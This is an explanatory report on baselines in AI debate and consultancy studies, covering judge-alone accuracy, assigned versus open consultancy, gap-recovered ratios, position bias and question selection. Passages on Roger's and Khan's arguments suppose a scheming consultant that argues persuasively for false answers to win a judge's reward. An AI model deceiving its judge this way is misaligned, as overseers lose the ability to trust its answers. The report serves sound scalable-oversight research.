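# Judge-alone and direct-answer baselines in studies of AI debate and consultancy

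## The conditions in a debate study and what each gives the judge

Debate is a method for supervising AI models that know more than their supervisors. Two strong models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Debate is one of several proposals in scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback on tasks where they outperform the people giving it.

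The problem comes from a current training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful, which is different from being truthful.

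Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second model to find faults in the first model's answer. Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model won. The game is zero-sum, so each model does best by maximising its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument down to a statement simple enough to assess, rather than weigh everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

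In the mathematical version, a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm H stands in for the judge. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q, which covers the problems in the complexity class P. With one adviser supplying a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is some x that passes the check". Adding an opponent who may reply with any y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debate reaches all of PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real models will not play optimally. The three cases (no help, one adviser, two opponents) are roughly the conditions that experimenters later compared.

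A debate study needs questions that the experimenter can answer but the judge cannot. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) suggested "sandwiching", which means choosing a task where the model's ability lies between that of a less capable and a more capable group of people, then testing whether the less capable group can use the model to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) simplified the design by replacing the more capable group with a test set whose answers are known, and debate studies generally do the same.

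### One question under every condition

Much of the debate literature uses QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Researchers usually keep two answers per question, the right one and a wrong one, but they differ in how they choose the wrong one. Michael and colleagues took the option that human annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used the best distractor in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) generally drew a wrong option at random in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

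In this invented example, the question is why a ship's captain turns back. Answer A is that the fuel is leaking, and answer B is that she has stopped trusting her navigator. The story supports B.

A judge working alone gets the question and the two answers but not the story. Since the story is fiction, general knowledge should help little. Khan and colleagues include this condition partly to check for contamination, the possibility that the judge model's training data included the dataset.

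In assigned consultancy, the judge also hears from one strong model, the consultant, which has read the story and argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it. If that answer is A, the judge reads a case for the leaking fuel, with quotations, and can question the consultant, but hears nobody argue for B. The judge doesn't know whether the assigned answer is the true one, which it is half the time. Michael and colleagues assigned the answer at random in each session, while Khan and colleagues ran every question both ways and averaged the results. Michael and colleagues introduced the condition as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a single unreliable expert and a rater who can't check what the expert says. The even split also puts the judge in the same starting position as in a debate, where one of two answers is right and nothing favours either. But it means that a judge who believes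 every consultant scores 50%, which makes the condition easy to beat.

Open consultancy differs from assigned consultancy only in that the consultant picks the side, arguing for the answer it would give itself. The judge's screen may look the same, but the chance that the advice is right now depends on the consultant's accuracy. If the strong model gets nine in ten such questions right, the advice is right nine times in ten. For this condition, Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from their assigned consultancies, keeping those where the assigned side matched the answer the consultant model gave when asked directly.

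Open consultancy can be scored by the judge's verdict or by the consultant's own answer, and the two scores measure different things. Kenton and colleagues use the judge's verdict. Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, commented on the Alignment Forum post presenting the study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, that he meant people to train the consultant to be convincing and then just trust it. He added that the accuracy of trusting an honest consultant "is just QA accuracy", meaning the strong model's own score. The study's team replied that they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would receive in training, for which the judge's verdict is the right measure.

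In debate, the judge reads a case for A and a case for B, both from debaters who know the story. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds in which the debaters wrote simultaneously, and the judge chose after reading the whole transcript. In an interactive version, the judge can comment between rounds. They allowed each debater 150 words per argument and a consultant 300, up to 900 words in total, so the debate judge gets no more text than the consultancy judge. Michael and colleagues, whose main experiments used human debaters, let the judge decide when to stop and applied a small penalty for each extra round. Without a limit of some kind, the debaters could end up revealing the entire story, and they would no longer know more than the judge.

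Quotations matter here because, as Irving and colleagues warned, people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever sees the coin. Khan and colleagues therefore built a tool that marks a quotation as verified when it matches the story word for word, and they instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Some debates let a participant choose a side. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends its own answer and the other must oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic can agree or disagree with it, so the judge may see two speakers on the same side. The judge then says whether the solution is correct.

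That design allows one more condition, answer-only judging, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but no arguments. For the captain's question, the judge would see "B" and say whether it is right or wrong.

The full-information judge gets the story and no adviser. Khan and colleagues treat this judge's accuracy as a reasonable upper bound on what a judge could achieve with a debate. They ran this condition only with model judges. For human judges, they used an accuracy figure from QuALITY's creators.

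The last condition is the strong direct answer, which involves no judge. The experimenters give the strong model the question, the two answers and the story, and score its reply. If the model picks B, anyone who simply accepts its answer also picks B.

### What the papers call these conditions

The names differ from paper to paper, sometimes in ways that invite mistakes. A dash means that the paper has no clear counterpart.

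| Condition | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues | Bowman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | judge's prior credences, recorded before the first argument | naive judge | QA without article; direct question-answering | judge Direct QA (JDQA) | Unassisted Human |
| Assigned consultancy | consultancy | consultancy | consultancy | – | – |
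| Open consultancy | – | – | open consultancy | open consultancy | Human + Model (roughly) |
| Debate | debate | debate; interactive debate | debate; open debate | proposer-critic debate | – |
| Answer-only judging | – | – | – | openings-only consultancy | – |
| Full-information judge | – | expert judge | QA with article | – | Expert Human (nearest match) |
| Strong direct answer | – | – | debater's or consultant's answer under direct QA | debater Direct QA (DDQA) | Model |

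"Direct QA" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Kenton and colleagues use it for the judge's unaided answer when they compare debate with direct question-answering, but for the strong model's answer when they explain how an open consultant's side is determined. Elasky and colleagues report Direct QA for both judge and debater. A sentence like "debate beat direct QA" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whose answer it refers to.

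The second paper's Direct QA score measures how often a model solves the whole task, for instance by producing the exact grid for a logic puzzle, while its judges only label someone else's solution right or wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, solves 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, whereas random guessing would label about half of the proposed solutions correctly. Direct QA scores are therefore not comparable with judging accuracy, and the fair "no arguments" comparison for such a judge is answer-only judging.

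The meaning of "expert" also varies between papers. Khan and colleagues call the debaters experts, and their expert judge is the ordinary judge given access to the story. In Bowman and colleagues' study, the expert humans are different people from the participants, and the experts' scores come from published estimates.

### Three accuracies and a ratio

The rest of this report uses three reference scores. J is judge-alone accuracy, how often the judge is right when given only the question and the answer options. F is the accuracy of the full-information judge. S is how often the strong model is right when asked directly, so it is also the score of a person who always trusts the model. Papers don't always give S its own name. Kenton and colleagues, for example, report it as the share of questions on which the open consultant picked the correct side (88% for tasks with a source text).

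J measures the judge's ability, while S measures the debaters'. J and F differ in what the judge may read. If the judge and debaters are the same model, F and S are the same measurement, apart from details of prompting.

Gap recovered is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a protocol closes:

gap recovered = (debate accuracy − J) / (F − J)

With a model as judge, Khan and colleagues report 48% accuracy for the judge alone, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% for the judge who has the story. Debate adds 27.6 points out of a possible 44.5, so it recovers about 0.62 of the gap. This ratio depends heavily on the accuracy of the judge with the story. If that had been only 80%, the same debates would have scored 0.86. The ratio also becomes unstable as that accuracy approaches the judge-alone accuracy, because a point or two of noise is then divided by a very small gap. Studies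 that report the ratio should give the raw accuracies next to it.

### Hidden text and shared information

The captain's question is a hidden-text task, in which the debaters have the story and the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks extractive. The judge may be as capable as the debaters and still be unable to answer, because it lacks the text. This makes it easy for an experimenter to create a large gap between judge and debaters by withholding the text, and to get a ceiling for the judge's performance by providing it.

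In a shared-information task, such as the standard case of a mathematics problem, the judge sees everything the debaters see but lacks the skill or knowledge to judge it well. Kenton and colleagues call the text-only tasks of this type closed. Kenton and colleagues also argue that the gap between people and very capable AI will extend to areas such as mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge, so a test that only withholds a text captures just part of it. When a text is hidden, debaters can persuade the judge of the truth by quoting the right passage, but in a shared-information task their arguments have to help the judge check something already in view.

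In a shared-information task, the judge alone already has full information, so F equals J and the formula above divides by zero. Using S as the ceiling instead gives the ratio (debate accuracy − J) / (S − J).

A few studies gave judges limited access to the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier work by Parrish and colleagues in which judges could read the story only briefly. Bowman and colleagues likewise gave their participants five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their unassisted participants had some access to the story, so J from such a study should not go in the same column as J from a study that hid the story completely.

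### Three questions, three comparisons

To test whether debate helps the judge more than a one-sided adviser does, a study has to compare debate with consultancy, and the result may depend on whether the consultancy is assigned or open. Testing whether debate beats no help requires J, and testing whether it beats trusting the strong model requires S, measured on the same questions with the same answer options. Bowman and colleagues made the last two comparisons for chat assistance instead of debate, comparing people who chatted with an assistant with both unassisted people and the model alone.

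The answers can easily differ. On a hypothetical set of mathematics problems, the judge alone might get 70%, the strong model 85%, assigned consultancy 62% and debate 73%. Debate then beats consultancy by 11 points but the unaided judge by only 3, recovering 0.2 of the gap between the judge alone and the strong model. Someone who skipped the debate and copied the strong model's answers would have scored 12 points higher than the judge did with debate, at least as long as the model had no reason to mislead them.

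## Why beating consultancy does not show that debate helps

In the mathematics example above, the judge scored 62% with assigned consultancy, eight points below its unaided score. This can easily happen with an ordinary judge, because the experimenters assign the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer on trust for a share d of the questions, and otherwise ignores the consultant and answers as it would alone. The answers it takes on trust are right half the time, so

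assigned consultancy accuracy = d/2 + (1 − d)J

Subtracting this from J leaves d(J − ½), the accuracy the judge loses by listening to the consultant. The loss is zero for a judge who starts at 50%, and it grows with the judge's own ability and with its trust in the consultant.

Suppose a judge working alone is right on J = 70% of questions, and defers to the consultant on d = 60% of them. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, the judge's accuracy with consultancy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%. If the same judge scores 68% after a debate, debate beats consultancy by 10 points but is still 2 points below the judge's accuracy alone.

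Under open consultancy, the answers the judge takes on trust are right as often as the strong model is, so the score becomes dS + (1 − d)J. With S = 88%, the figure from Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a source text, the same judge scores 52.8% + 28% = 80.8%, almost 13 points more than with debate. Only the judge's trust varies in the table.

| Share taken on trust (d) | Assigned consultancy | Lead of a 68% debate | Open consultancy | Lead of a 68% debate |
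|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | −2 | 70% | −2 |
| 30% | 64% | +4 | 75.4% | −7.4 |
| 60% | 58% | +10 | 80.8% | −12.8 |
| 90% | 52% | +16 | 86.2% | −18.2 |

An experimenter can estimate d from how often the judge sides with an assigned consultant. A judge of this kind agrees with the consultant on every question it takes on trust and on half of the rest, so its agreement rate is (1 + d)/2. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael) reports that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which gives d = 44%.

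Real judges also read the arguments, and they may accept a true case more often than a false one. If a is the acceptance rate when the consultant is right and b the rate when it is wrong, accuracy under assigned consultancy is ½ + (a − b)/2. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges started close to 50%, with an initial probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. For such judges the simple formula gives about 50% accuracy at any level of trust, but they scored 74% with a consultant, so they must have accepted true cases roughly 48 percentage points more often than false ones. Because they started near 50%, debate's 84% was also a large gain over no help.

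When the judge alone already scores well above chance, debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge much. Kenton and colleagues found that debate also beat consultancy on tasks without a hidden text, but on those tasks it had little or no advantage over the unaided judge.

High agreement with the consultant also limits the judge's accuracy in assigned consultancy, however good the arguments are. If the judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time, it accepts at least 80% of the wrong answers, and its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Arnesen and colleagues say that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues reported that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Some of the decline under consultancy was inevitable, because the judge's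 accuracy is exactly 50% when the consultant always wins. Khan and colleagues added that point to their data when fitting the trend line.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant and from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate. The final gap is 10.1 points, but only 6.9 of them come from improvement under debate. Another 1.4 come from the decline under consultancy, and the remaining 1.8 were present before the judges saw any arguments. Debate helped these judges, but by less than the comparison with consultancy suggests. AI judges can lose more accuracy under consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it cut the accuracy of initially correct AI judges from 92% to 75%, though it raised that of initially wrong ones from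 11% to 21%.

### The case for assigned consultancy

Researchers who use assigned consultancy don't propose it as a way of getting answers. One of them said so in a reply to Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), explaining that the even split serves the narrower question of how much useful information each method gives the supervisor.

Suppose an experiment compared debate, where neither answer is favoured at the start, with a single model known to be right 90% of the time. The judge could score 90% by always agreeing with the model, without supervising it. Starting both conditions at 50% removes the advantage of always agreeing and leaves more room for a difference between the conditions to show. The same researcher added that supervisors in practice would probably concentrate on cases where the model is wrong, which would move the mix of right and wrong answers back towards 50/50.

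There is also the worst-case argument that assigned consultancy deliberately produces the misleading behaviour that training on human feedback might cause by accident, so people can study it now. Michael and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a model trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the even split gives an experiment equal power to detect effects where the model is right and where it is wrong. With 200 questions and a model that is right 90% of the time, an open consultancy yields only 20 wrong cases, whereas an assigned one yields 100. But they also note that someone supervising a real model usually believes it is right most of the time, and that this belief may itself bias their judgment. An experiment can't measure this effect if the consultant is wrong half the time.

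The acceptance rates suggest a further defence of assigning the consultant correct and incorrect answers equally often. Since accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2, a judge gets above 50% only by accepting true cases more often than false ones. A judge who always believes the model scores 50%, however reliable the model would be if it chose its own answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with letting the model choose. In its hypothetical OpenTrust protocol, the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are truthful enough for OpenTrust to beat any protocol with a weak judge and a strong model, although it involves no oversight. In a test on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time.

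Assigned consultancy is a reasonable way to test whether an opposing voice helps a judge who would otherwise hear one unreliable adviser, but a poor way to test whether the judge needed to hear anyone. Kenton and colleagues concede that "it's likely that consultancy is a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They would count it as strong evidence for debate if debate clearly beat the unaided judge, or even matched a judge who had read the article. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that a win over this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Consultancy did worse than the judge alone on their measure of how far a protocol rewards honesty.

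### Letting the consultant choose its side

Roger proposes training the consultant to be convincing and then trusting it, which changes the training as well as the choice of side. The strong model picks an answer and justifies it, the weaker judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the model's reward.

This is supposed to work even with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals. If the model can argue more convincingly for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and knows it, then arguing for the correct answer earns more reward, whatever those goals are. Regular consultancy makes less use of this advantage because the judge sees only one argument and has to know whether it is as convincing as an argument for the correct answer would be.

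The step is sound for questions where c_c is larger. Where the two are equal, a schemer loses nothing by choosing the wrong answer, but the judge would still be right half the time with a randomly assigned consultant. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In one of his toy models, an argument's convincingness is mostly noise, but the correct side's average is slightly higher. The correct side's convincingness, c_c, is normally distributed with mean ε, and the incorrect side's, c_i, with mean −ε. Both have a standard deviation σ that is much larger than ε. In a debate, the judge compares one draw of each, so the correct side wins with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about 56% if ε is a tenth of σ. The open consultant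 can't foresee the noise, so it always chooses the side with the higher average, which is the correct one.

That perfect score depends on the consultant not knowing which argument would persuade this particular judge, one of the assumptions Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. A consultant that could predict this would choose the persuasive argument, true or false, and open consultancy would fall to the same 56%. More capable models will presumably predict judges better. The same objection applies to another of Roger's examples, in which the judge understands only the rare quotations in Spanish and the model, not knowing this, tells the truth to be safe.

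Roger's point about reasoning is stronger. If a problem takes a long calculation, a model that must defend an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half the time the result would count against it. An open consultant can do the calculation before choosing a side. The researcher who defended the even split answered that a model trained through debate could do this too, by choosing the answer it expects to win with and then debating it against the next most likely one. On this view, the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger agreed that debate would get the same benefits when used as a reward, and accepted regular consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

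Roger's scheme still needs assigned consultancy to train the judge. If the judge learned that the model usually chooses correctly, it would give the model the highest score every time, and the model would stop learning. He therefore recommends training the judge on questions with known answers and randomly assigned sides.

The existing experiments do not test the full proposal, which is open consultancy with reinforcement learning. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both regular consultancy and debate on QuALITY, assuming that training. Kenton and colleagues tested it without the training, as did Recchia and colleagues, who note that even this weaker version is hard to beat reliably. Elasky and colleagues, also without it, found that debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

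Akbir Khan, the first author of the persuasiveness experiments, rejected the starting assumption. He said he could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and that a judge who heard only one of these arguments would accept it. In a debate the judge can accept only one, so the decision depends on comparing them. He saw no reason to believe that c_c exceeds c_i in consultancy, and argued that convincingness depends on the protocol as well as the argument. For questions where the false case is more convincing, he preferred regular consultancy, because a scheming open consultant would exploit all of them.

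In the √3 example both acceptance rates are 100%, so assigned consultancy scores 50% and open consultancy's score depends entirely on the consultant's honesty. Debate makes the judge pick one answer, but this helps only if the judge can recognise the flaw in the false proof after also seeing the other argument. Otherwise debate also scores 50%.

The results of Khan and colleagues partly support both men. Human judges, reading arguments about short stories, scored 78% under consultancy, so they accepted true cases 56 points more often than false ones without seeing an opposing case. Model judges scored 54%, a gap of only 8 points, so truth gave consultants little advantage with them. Wrong-side consultants also gained more than right-side ones when the experimenters selected for persuasive arguments. These figures are averages, and a strategic open consultant needs only some individual questions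 on which the false case is stronger.

Roger conceded that he may have overstated how much better open consultancy is than regular consultancy. He agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, in large part because interactions between arguments matter. He said it was an empirical question when, and on which tasks, these interactions start to matter. He still thought people should be able to identify the kinds of questions where the judge has no signal. This is the weakest part of his answer, because the lack of signal isn't apparent to a judge that finds each √3 proof convincing. Someone would have to show the judge both arguments separately and notice that it accepted both.

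### Double consultancy

In double consultancy, two consultants argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both cases together before deciding. Arnesen and colleagues ran it on QuALITY with the story hidden. They also ran ordinary "single" consultancy and an intermediate version, ensembled consultancy, in which the judge assesses the two consultancies separately and the experimenters average the judge's probabilities.

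Averaging a judge's probabilities across the two consultancies offsets its tendency to agree with the consultant. Suppose the judge assigns 80% probability to the correct answer after hearing the case for it, but only 30% after hearing the case for the wrong answer. Scored separately, the judge is right once and wrong once. The average is 55% for the correct answer, so the ensembled verdict is right.

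| Condition | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | a case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | both cases in view at once |
| Debate | 77% | each side can respond to the other |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate appear even when neither side responds to the other. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond, as after two-turn debates. The other two points may not come from refutation either. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants to win single consultancies and the debaters to win debates, so the two groups learned to argue differently.

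A deferential judge doesn't explain the low score for single consultancy here either. Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned the judge to remove that tendency, and it sided with the consultant about half the time or less. Hearing only one side lowers accuracy even without deference, at least when the judge can't see the story. Elasky and colleagues use "double consultancy" to mean adding a second, independent consultant so that consultancy uses as much computation to generate answers as debate does, so it's worth checking how a paper defines the term before comparing figures.

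In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues tried something similar with a model that people had reason to trust. The 192 participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

Whether debate beats consultancy can depend on how often the model is right. Suppose hearing both sides raises judge accuracy by 12 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 4 points when the model is right. If the model is right half the time, the average gain is 4 points. If it is right 75% of the time, the average gain is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0.

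### What a study with only a consultancy comparison can claim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that debate leads to more accurate verdicts than consultancy does "when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time". Without that condition, the claim would cover any single adviser, including one that is right nine times in ten, and would need further measurements to support it.

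| Claim | What the study must also measure |
|---|---|
| Debate beat a consultant who was wrong half the time | nothing further |
| Debate made the judge more accurate | J |
| Debate beat a single model that chose its own side | open consultancy |
| Debate was more accurate than trusting the strong model | S |
| The judge benefited from the debaters' replies to each other | double consultancy, with the same models and training |

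If judges are at least as accurate with consultancy as they are alone, then debate that beats consultancy also beats giving the judge no help. When the questions are about a fictional story the judge can't see, judge-alone accuracy is probably near 50%, so it is plausible that debate helps if it beats consultancy. But judge-alone accuracy would be higher if the judge model had seen the story in training or if the wrong answer were easy to rule out, so the study should still measure it.

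If a study includes only assigned consultancy, it helps to report separately how often the judge accepts the answer of a right consultant (a) and a wrong one (b). Readers can then estimate the judge's score with a consultant who is right a share S of the time as S × a + (1 − S)(1 − b). For the judge with J = 70% and d = 60%, a is 88% and b is 72%, which gives 80.8% at S = 88%, as before. With real data, the estimate will probably be a little high. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had chosen than against assigned ones, perhaps because the questions where consultants chose wrongly were harder.

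## Measuring what the judge can answer alone

To measure judge-alone accuracy, the experimenter gives the same judge the same questions, answer options and answer format as in the debate experiment, but no transcript. A mistake in any part of this setup can shift the result by several points, which may be more than debate adds on tasks without a hidden text.

### The same judge

A model judge should keep the same version, sampling settings and, as far as possible, prompt across conditions. The baseline prompt has to differ somewhat, since it can't ask the judge to weigh arguments it hasn't seen. But researchers tend to spend more time on the debate prompt, because debate is what they are studying, and a neglected baseline prompt makes debate look better than it is.

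Elasky and colleagues measured how much the judge's instructions can matter. Their original prompt told the judge to work through an example before deciding, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They deleted these four instructions and reran only the judging, on about 970 programming problems. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

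| What the judge sees | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 |
| Solution and debate | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Debate's lead | 17.2 | 10.1 |

Instructions meant to make the judge more careful had mostly hurt its performance when it worked without a critic. Simplifying the prompt barely changed a larger judge's score when it saw only the solution (80.1 with the original prompt and 78.8 with the simpler one). Several prompts are worth trying for the unaided judge, but choosing between them on a separate set of questions avoids inflating J, as choosing on the test questions would.

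Human judges can't forget a debate they have read, so an experiment has to measure their unaided accuracy before the debate, with other people, or on other questions. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% on 24 questions without a transcript and 88% on a different set of 47 after debates, but one set may have been harder than the other. The 480 unaided judgments also provide less information than 480 separate questions would, because about 20 people answered each question. If those people always agreed, the standard error of the 60% score would be 10 points instead of 2. Chance would still be unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points, but it could easily explain a gap of 5.

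### The same questions and options

On a hidden-text task with two options, a J well above 50% means the judge is getting answers from general knowledge, the wording of the options or its training data. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing against consultancy on such tasks, which can't reveal this problem.

BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a judge that answers them correctly without the article is probably using general knowledge. Kenton and colleagues warn that models probably know many of the facts already and may not need the article. With the QuALITY stories, the main worry is that the model has memorised the answers, but the 48% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for their model judge alone doesn't suggest that it has.

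A judge can also sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. Cutting a question from four options to two can leave "all of the above" with only one answer above it, so Khan and colleagues checked the pairs by hand for their human experiments. Automatically generated wrong answers carry a similar risk. For the logic dataset PrOntoQA, Kenton and colleagues made the wrong answer by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct chain of reasoning. A judge who doesn't follow the logic might still notice that the altered text reads oddly.

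A simple check is to show the judge the options without the question. If it still scores above 50%, the wording of the options hints at the answer. If its score falls to 50%, knowledge or memory more likely explains the original result, and the experimenter can try stories published after the model's training ended.

A high J changes what the debate score means, but it doesn't ruin a study. If the human judges who scored 60% knew the answer to a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest, debate could help only with the other four fifths. A debate score of 88% would then mean 85% accuracy on those questions.

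The order of the options also affects the score, because many model judges favour either the first answer or the second. A judge that knows the answer to 20% of questions and picks the first option on the rest would score 60% if the correct answer came first half the time, 68% if it came first on 60% of questions, and 100% if it always came first. Kenton and colleagues, citing private communication, report that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used only one order. For their reported results, Khan and colleagues had model judges read each transcript in both orders and averaged the scores.

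Running both orders also shows how often the judge is guessing. The judge in the example would change its verdict on 80% of questions if the options were swapped. Khan and colleagues found the largest position bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model they tested for it. Human judges showed little position bias, except when they had no transcript. Since the bias can differ between conditions, an unbalanced order can create or hide a gap between J and debate accuracy.

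Kenton and colleagues tested whether it is worth running each question with the answers in both orders. Doing so made no significant difference to average accuracy and reduced the variance only slightly. Their judges often favoured one position, more strongly in debate than in the other conditions, and seeing both orders didn't remove this bias. The researchers conclude that randomising the order is enough.

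Random assignment of the answer order is reasonable for a large set of questions. With 128 questions, however, it puts the correct answer first on 72 or more of them about one time in eleven, and with 72 the judge in the example would score 65% instead of 60%. Fixing the order with the correct answer first on exactly half the questions avoids this without any drawback, as long as both conditions use the same order.

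### Questions chosen because the judge failed them

The obvious way to find questions that are hard for the judge is to run the judge once and keep the questions it gets wrong. Its score on those questions in that run is 0% by construction, so the run can't serve as the baseline.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Out of 500 questions, it gets about 200 wrong. If the experimenter asks those 200 again without giving the judge any help, it gets about 120 (60%) right. An experimenter who used the first run as the baseline could add a worthless debate before the second run and report an improvement from 0% to 60% on those 200 questions.

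Real questions differ in difficulty, so keeping only the ones the judge gets wrong does select harder questions. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on half of 500 questions and 30% of the time on the other half. It again averages 60% and fails about 200, but now 175 of the failures come from the harder half. On a fresh attempt, it gets about 75 of those 200 right, so the correct baseline for them is 37.5%.

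The remedy is to measure J again after choosing the questions. If the judge runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time, the same prompt will usually produce the same wrong answers. This doesn't prove that the judge can't answer the questions, because any change to the prompt, including adding a debate transcript, can change an answer the judge was unsure about. A fairer baseline rewords the question or adds an unrelated text about as long as the transcript.

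Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting questions based on other people's answers. They kept questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the annotators with only 45 seconds to look at the story got right. Then they measured their own judges on those questions.

### The same answer format

By default, Kenton and colleagues told the judge in every condition to give only the number of its answer. The debate judge does this after reading several hundred words of argument about the problem, while the unaided judge must answer at once. If the debate judge does better, the reason may be only that someone worked through the problem in writing. Ruling this out requires letting the unaided judge reason before answering too. For tasks without a hidden text, Khan and colleagues recommend this baseline or one with example questions in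 the prompt.

When Kenton and colleagues let the judge reason step by step before answering, accuracy tended to fall or not to change significantly, which surprised them. They guess that a weak judge that does its own reasoning gives less weight to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better. This could explain a drop in debate or consultancy, but not a drop when the judge works alone, because it then has no one else's reasoning to consider.

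Putting six example questions with their answers in the prompt didn't consistently help either. But Khan and colleagues found that two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on debates by about six points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. Results from one set of judges evidently don't carry over to another. With a new judge, the safest course is to try each setting both with debate and with the judge alone, then compare the best version of each.

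The clearest mistake in this comparison is to allow reasoning in only one condition. If the debate judge explains its verdict and the unaided judge may only write "1" or "2", the gap between them includes any effect of the explanation. Running the unaided judge with and without reasoning shows how large that effect is.

A judge may also fail to give a usable answer. With six examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge used by Kenton and colleagues, failed to answer after debates on three datasets, probably because the text had become too long for it. Counting such failures as wrong answers lowers debate's measured accuracy for a reason unrelated to the arguments. Dropping them from only one condition means the conditions are compared on different questions. Elasky and colleagues compare only questions with valid verdicts in every condition, which excluded fewer than 5%. If the share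 were much larger, the study should report results both with the failures counted as wrong and with those questions excluded from every condition.

### Matching the computation

A debate takes far more computation than one unaided answer. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, each of two debaters wrote four versions of its argument in each of three rounds, and the model then picked the most persuasive one. Each debate therefore took 30 calls to the strong model and one to the judge, while the unaided judge made only one call.

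In a matched control, the judge answers alone many times, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The table shows how this would affect the two judges from the selection example, who both average 60%, if their attempts were independent.

| Unaided attempts per question | Right 60% of the time on every question | Right 90% of the time on half, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
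| 3 | 65% | 59% |
| 31 | 87% | 50% |

Voting over repeated answers selects the one the judge gives most often, so it removes random slips but also makes the judge consistently wrong on questions it usually gets wrong. Experimenters can't predict the effect from average accuracy, so they have to run the vote. Voting should have little effect on a hidden-text task, because repeated guessing doesn't give the judge the missing story.

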